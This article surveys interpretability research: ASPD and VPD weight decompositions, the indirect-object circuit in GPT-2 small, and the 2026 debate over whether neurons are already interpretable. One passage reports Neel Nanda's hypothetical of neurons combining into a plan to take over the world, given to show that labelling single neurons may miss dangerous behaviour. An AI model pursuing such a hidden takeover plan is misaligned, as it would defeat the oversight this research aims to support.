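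The intruder score measures how readable the dictionary is and gives little information about ASPD's weights. A component counts as active exactly when its latent is, so the test would use the same passages whatever the directions u and v were.

Editing tests the weights, but the ratios overstate how selectively the edits change the target latent. On Qwen-3-8B, only 5.3% of the change fell on the target latent with ASPD, compared with 2.0% with VPD. The ratios differ more than these percentages because random ASPD edits hit the target less often than random VPD edits.

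In another test, a language model compared passages for each component with passages for the output latent the component affected most. In all three models, the passages were more alike for ASPD's pairs than for random pairs. However, the procedure favours latents that are active on the same tokens as the component, and passages for such pairs would look alike anyway.

VPD's poor results may be partly due to its settings. When the researchers ignored components with an importance below 0.1, its intruder score rose to 0.53 on GPT-2 small but stayed near chance on the larger models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also had trouble applying VPD to single matrices. The original version did not match the model's predictions closely enough for their comparison, so they replaced its main loss with a local one.

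### A circuit that researchers already knew

Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and looked for a known mechanism for indirect object identification. In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer the name mover heads away from "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

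ASPD's training did not use this circuit, but Cao and colleagues used it to choose which heads and positions to examine. The table gives their interpretations of some components. The first part of a head's number is its layer.

| Head | Known role | Components found |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token | Reads "John" and names in general; writes "follows a name" |
| 3.0 | Detects repeated tokens | Matches "John" with "John"; writes a signal for repeated names |
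| 5.5 | Attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one | Matches names with tokens that follow a name; writes a repetition signal |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | Attends to names, more strongly if repeated; writes components that suppress certain names or promote male or female pronouns |
| 9.6 | Name mover | Reads "female, woman"; promotes female names and suppresses male ones |

The researchers linked components across heads by multiplying how strongly one component writes by the dot product of its write direction and the next component's read direction. The repetition signals from heads 3.0 and 5.5 were among those heads' four largest contributions to the components that head 8.6 reads. This ranking excludes contributions from other heads, and the calculation omits the rescaling between layers.

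Tests on artificial text and edits to the model both support the labels. In one test, the researchers repeated a sequence of 60 random tokens and checked which components became more active in the second copy. The repetition component of head 5.5 ranked fifth among those that read substantially from that head. In the edits, deleting one query component and one key component from head 8.6 greatly reduced its attention from "to" to the second "John", and a similar deletion in head 5.5 removed its usual attention pattern. Cao and colleagues report these changes in attention, but not whether the edited model still answered "Mary".

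Their account of the name mover looks incomplete. Gender distinguishes Mary from John but not from another woman. Wang and colleagues drew names at random and found that name movers copy names in general. ASPD produced no component specific to "Mary", and the researchers examined only one prompt. They say more components per matrix might give finer distinctions.

### What agreement with a known circuit can show

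*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing this task: the answer is a single token, researchers can vary the names and sentence patterns, and they can compare results with earlier findings. Some failures are also easier to see when the circuit is already known. For example, finding nothing about repetition in head 3.0 would have counted against ASPD.

But the known circuit is an incomplete explanation. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads, and their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that it also works on altered prompts that the published algorithm should not be able to solve.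 A method's results could therefore match the published explanation where that explanation is wrong.

Knowing the expected circuit also affects the search. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that automated systems can reproduce published circuits from memory or by informed guessing. They also found that a head in another model, Pythia-160M, attended most to the previous token in only 42% of the cases they checked, though earlier researchers had labelled it a previous-token head. People who expect a head to have a certain role can accept a label too easily. Cao and colleagues searched lists of high-scoring components for ones that fitted the circuit, and some of those they chose ranked only eighth or tenth. In head 4.11, the four strongest pairs involved components that were active on nearly every token of the prompt and had no clear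 meaning.

The known circuit is most useful for checking whether ASPD can add detail to an existing explanation. It doesn't show whether someone could use ASPD to find an unknown circuit, because they would have to choose among 442,368 components without knowing where to look.

### Errors the dictionary can pass on

Tying components to a dictionary should reduce the computation needed to find them. ASPD can train on a matrix's input and output without running the rest of the model for every proposed ablation. VPD also has to search for damaging ablations and train a small transformer to predict importances. Cao and colleagues do not compare how much computation the two methods use, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

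However, mistakes in the dictionary also affect the components. Suppose absorption has left a "names" latent inactive on "John" because a separate "John" latent covers that case. The gate of the "names" component is then closed on "John", even if the original matrix treats all names alike. Training can compensate by giving the "John" component a copy of the same operation, but the decomposition would then show two mechanisms where the network has one. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* gives feature splitting as one reason to decompose weights instead of activations, and ASPD may reintroduce this problem.

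Labels can also be misleading because they come from features of the residual stream, which contains much that a given matrix never uses. Cao and colleagues assume that a component tied to an unused feature will end up small. They chose the residual stream because codes trained on a matrix's own input often gave components that were almost never active. For attention output matrices, they use the stream after the attention layer has written to it, so the gates can depend on information the layer has just produced. A label such as "repeated name" then describes what the stream contains when the component acts, which may not be what the component computed.

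The paper does not test for inherited errors directly. It uses a separate sparse autoencoder so that ASPD is not judged by its own dictionary, but that autoencoder has a very similar design and could split or absorb features in the same way. Cao and colleagues note that several components for "token after a name" may result from feature splitting, but do not resolve the question. They do not report comparing training runs or trying the method on a toy network with known mechanisms. Either test would help, the first because an ordinary dictionary can change considerably from one run to the next.

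### Other ways to combine activations and weights

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains two dictionaries together, one at the input of a feed-forward layer and one at its output, so that each input latent affects few output latents. This simplifies the connections between features but does not divide the weights. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) uses a single sparse code both to rebuild a layer's input and to select rank-one pieces of weight, much as ASPD does. However, it builds this arrangement into a new network, so there is no existing mechanism that the pieces could misrepresent.

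Yan and colleagues use activations without a dictionary. They approximate a matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few coordinates and writes a few. The fit prioritizes directions the model uses often. An error of 0.1 along a direction whose average squared activation is 100 adds 0.1² × 100 = 1 to the loss, while an error of 1 along a direction where that average is 0.01 adds only 0.01.

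This takes less than 1% of the data that transcoders or VPD need to produce equally accurate replacements. In tests that included indirect object identification, the resulting circuits usually needed fewer connections. The units have no gates or attached latents, so they avoid a dictionary's errors, but a researcher still has to work out what each unit means.

Restricting the search to chosen inputs also reduces the computation it needs, without requiring a dictionary. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the weights needed for those inputs and leave everything else in one large remainder. For CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, this took about 7% of the computation of VPD's full decomposition of the four-layer language model and produced 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972.

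Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried the method on a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small. The model had learned to complete the Python phrases "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with "np" and "pd". They swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, which also swapped the completions and had little effect on other text. Training had not optimized for this swap, so the result is good evidence that the subcomponents carry out the association. But these were short, memorized phrases, and the method describes only the part of each mechanism that the chosen inputs activate.

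## Reading neurons directly: the 2026 dispute over superposition

Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because individual neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to be interpreted, and superposition seemed to explain why. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had helped make the original case when he and other researchers catalogued InceptionV1's neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

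He claims that people can now understand most neurons of modern networks individually. His theory is that networks learn by grouping related things together, and that they do not start packing unrelated things into the same neurons when they run short of room.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition were the cause, the network would have combined the two only because they rarely interfere, and the pairing would reveal almost nothing about cats or cars.

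Cammarata re-examined the images that activate this neuron and proposed that they share a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables and reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

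The flames and pool tables are better evidence for the V-shape description than the cats and cars are. Anyone looking for a property common to cat faces and car fronts will probably find one, but a neuron that only mixed cats with cars would not be expected to respond to a flame. However, the original description, quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, also included cat legs, which fit a V shape less obviously. Computer-drawn V shapes, like the curves Gorton used on curve detectors, would test the new description without cats or cars.

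According to passages quoted in *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind. Each detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. When a neuron puzzles him, Cammarata tries to describe it without using groups of nouns.

### The car hidden among dog neurons

Superposition requires both that a neuron mix several features and that a later part of the network be able to recover them separately. The example that introduced the idea for image models was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. In this circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and Cammarata and Olah assumed that later neurons combined those neurons' outputs to recover the car feature.

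Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. This removes a famous example, but other cases could still exist. Small networks can be trained to work this way, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network with 100 functions in 50 neurons appears to be an example. The dispute is about how common this is in networks trained on real images and text.

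### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's rival explanation for mixed neurons is recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

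If a network has fewer neurons, superposition predicts that each should take on more unrelated features, while recursive generalization predicts that neurons should cover broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for particular kinds. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports finding broader categories in the smaller ones and readable neurons at every size.

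These versions included architectural improvements that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of them are in the improved versions, with no change in model size or training data. This is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the original mixing, although the new architecture could also change which features the last layer has to represent.

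He also retrained the original architecture, whose deep layers were still hard to interpret, and tracked its least readable neurons during training. They had come to respond to a wider range of related things rather than to unrelated ones.

The difficulty with recursive generalization is that a chain of related steps can connect almost any two things. If a researcher can choose the steps after seeing the neuron, very few mixtures will count as arbitrary. Watching a neuron during training limits this freedom, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order. Another safeguard would be to mix passages that activate two randomly chosen neurons and see how often a labeller still finds a single meaning.

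The inputs that activate a neuron can have a real connection that is hard to see. Cammarata describes a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some web addresses in base64 and some Bengali text, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali led to a similar explanation.

### Counting neurons with one meaning

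Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits. He and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in Qwen models can take large values of either sign because each one multiplies two readings of its input x:

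activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x).

The directions g and u are learned, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If g · x is 3, SiLU(g · x) is about 2.86. Multiplying by u · x gives an activation of about 5.7 if u · x is 2, and −5.7 if u · x is −2. The neuron adds its output direction to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, so the two signs can serve different functions.

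The percentage of poles with one main job therefore can't be read as a percentage of neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent and 90% of poles had one main job, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Many of those neurons would still have two jobs, a different one at each pole.

The percentages also depend on how weak an activation the auditors count. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Errors can also go the other way. The auditing tool marked some of this neuron's activity as unrelated because it looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". When Cammarata counted only strong activations in the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

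The 97% measures something different from the 90%. A neuron with two related jobs doesn't have a single meaning, but it isn't an arbitrary mixture. The argument against superposition requires only that a neuron's jobs be related, but a researcher who wants to label each neuron with one short phrase needs each to have a single job.

### Why the figures from 2023 and 2026 differ

The older GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the more serious uncertainty is in judging whether a neuron has one main meaning.

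| Audit | Model | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | An automatically written explanation scored well | 1.7% of neurons |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | The neuron had one main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | The pole had one main job | About 90% of poles |

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the 2023 project, in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of every neuron and then scored it. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, meaning that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. The researchers noted that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. A low score could therefore mean that a neuron was hard to interpret or that GPT-4 had explained it badly.

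The 2026 audits tested whether a neuron had one main meaning. A neuron that responds to pointed shapes could pass and still fail the 2023 test, because "pointed shapes" might be too vague a description to predict when the neuron is active.

The difference between the two GPT-2 XL figures must come from better tools and a different standard, since the model is the same, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. The comparison with Qwen3-32B also changes the model, and counts poles instead of neurons. *I Can See Everything*, which is broadly favourable to the essay, warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Scoring new explanations of the same GPT-2 XL neurons by the 2023 method would show how much the tools have improved.

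### The technical paper

On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They began by removing weak activations. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A neuron's weak activations are usually the hardest to describe, so if the model performs almost as well without them, describing the strong ones may be enough.

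They then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more effect than any other. Some had several, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. Because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", one reader might call this a single neuron with an offshoot and another might call it polysemantic. Counting modes at least makes that disagreement explicit. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

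To test whether short descriptions were accurate, they had research agents write one for each neuron they evaluated and gave it to another model, which could then tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would separate its passages from most random text, though less easily from passages about Utah.

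Simulation is a more demanding test of the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which raised the model's loss, and then supplied activations that a model had guessed token by token from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73% of the repairable increase in loss. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

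### How many neurons a prediction needs

An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the removal test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them.

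The Goodfire result also looks less striking when the count includes an extra expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. According to inneratom-ai, their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. A neuron that receives only one kind of token will seem specialized in it. When the group sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet checked this in the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

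These counts show how much there is to read, but not that the neurons are hard to read. A complete account of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a clear label. Cammarata sees size as partly an advantage, because larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize, and because each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons can mean, as solved words do in a crossword.

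### Objections from other researchers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Nanda also objects that even correct labels for individual neurons would not reveal what the neurons do in combination. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs and far more combinations of three or more, so nobody could check them all one by one.

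Cammarata expects to find dangerous behaviour by mapping the whole network instead of searching it for a broad concept such as deception, which he thinks probably consists of many smaller parts. He calls it highly speculative that studying neurons and circuits might be most of what interpretability needs.

Others were harsher. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His estimate can be compatible with the 90% figure, because knowing what most neurons respond to is a small part of knowing how a model uses them together.

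The most enthusiastic reactions came largely from people outside interpretability. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. One observer quoted in *I Can See Everything* said such praise came from OpenAI staff who do not work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers mostly thought the work was "fine". *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful essay about the work, acknowledges that Cammarata could be right about neurons but wrong about what that implies.

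### What depends on the answer

If most neurons have a few related functions that researchers can describe, researchers no longer need a dictionary to start studying feed-forward layers. They would avoid the dictionary's reconstruction errors and its dependence on random starting weights, since the neurons are the same for everyone who examines the same trained model. A dictionary could still reveal useful combinations of neurons. For example, Gorton found latents for curves at orientations that no InceptionV1 neuron covered, so individual neurons seem to miss some features.

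Dictionaries would also keep a role in the residual stream. The stream has no neurons of its own and usually has fewer dimensions than a single feed-forward layer has neurons, so the directions those neurons write must overlap, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects a mixture of methods. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes feed-forward neurons as already fairly tractable. He suggests parameter decomposition for attention and, for the residual stream, a tool that finds small subspaces.

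Methods that group neurons would benefit because every neuron in a cluster would have a usable description. The clusters would be no more separate, because readable neurons can be as densely connected as unreadable ones. A neuron with several modes might also belong to several modules at once, which would favour dividing the weights over clustering the neurons.

If the claim fails because the labels are too loose, a cluster of neurons could contain many unrelated features, and the weights between neurons would be a poor guide to how features interact. Researchers would still need latents or weight components to separate the features. If it fails because combinations matter, the labels could be accurate and still miss the behaviour that safety researchers most want to find. In either case, feature dictionaries would still suffer from splitting and absorption, and two dictionaries trained on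 the same activations would still disagree.
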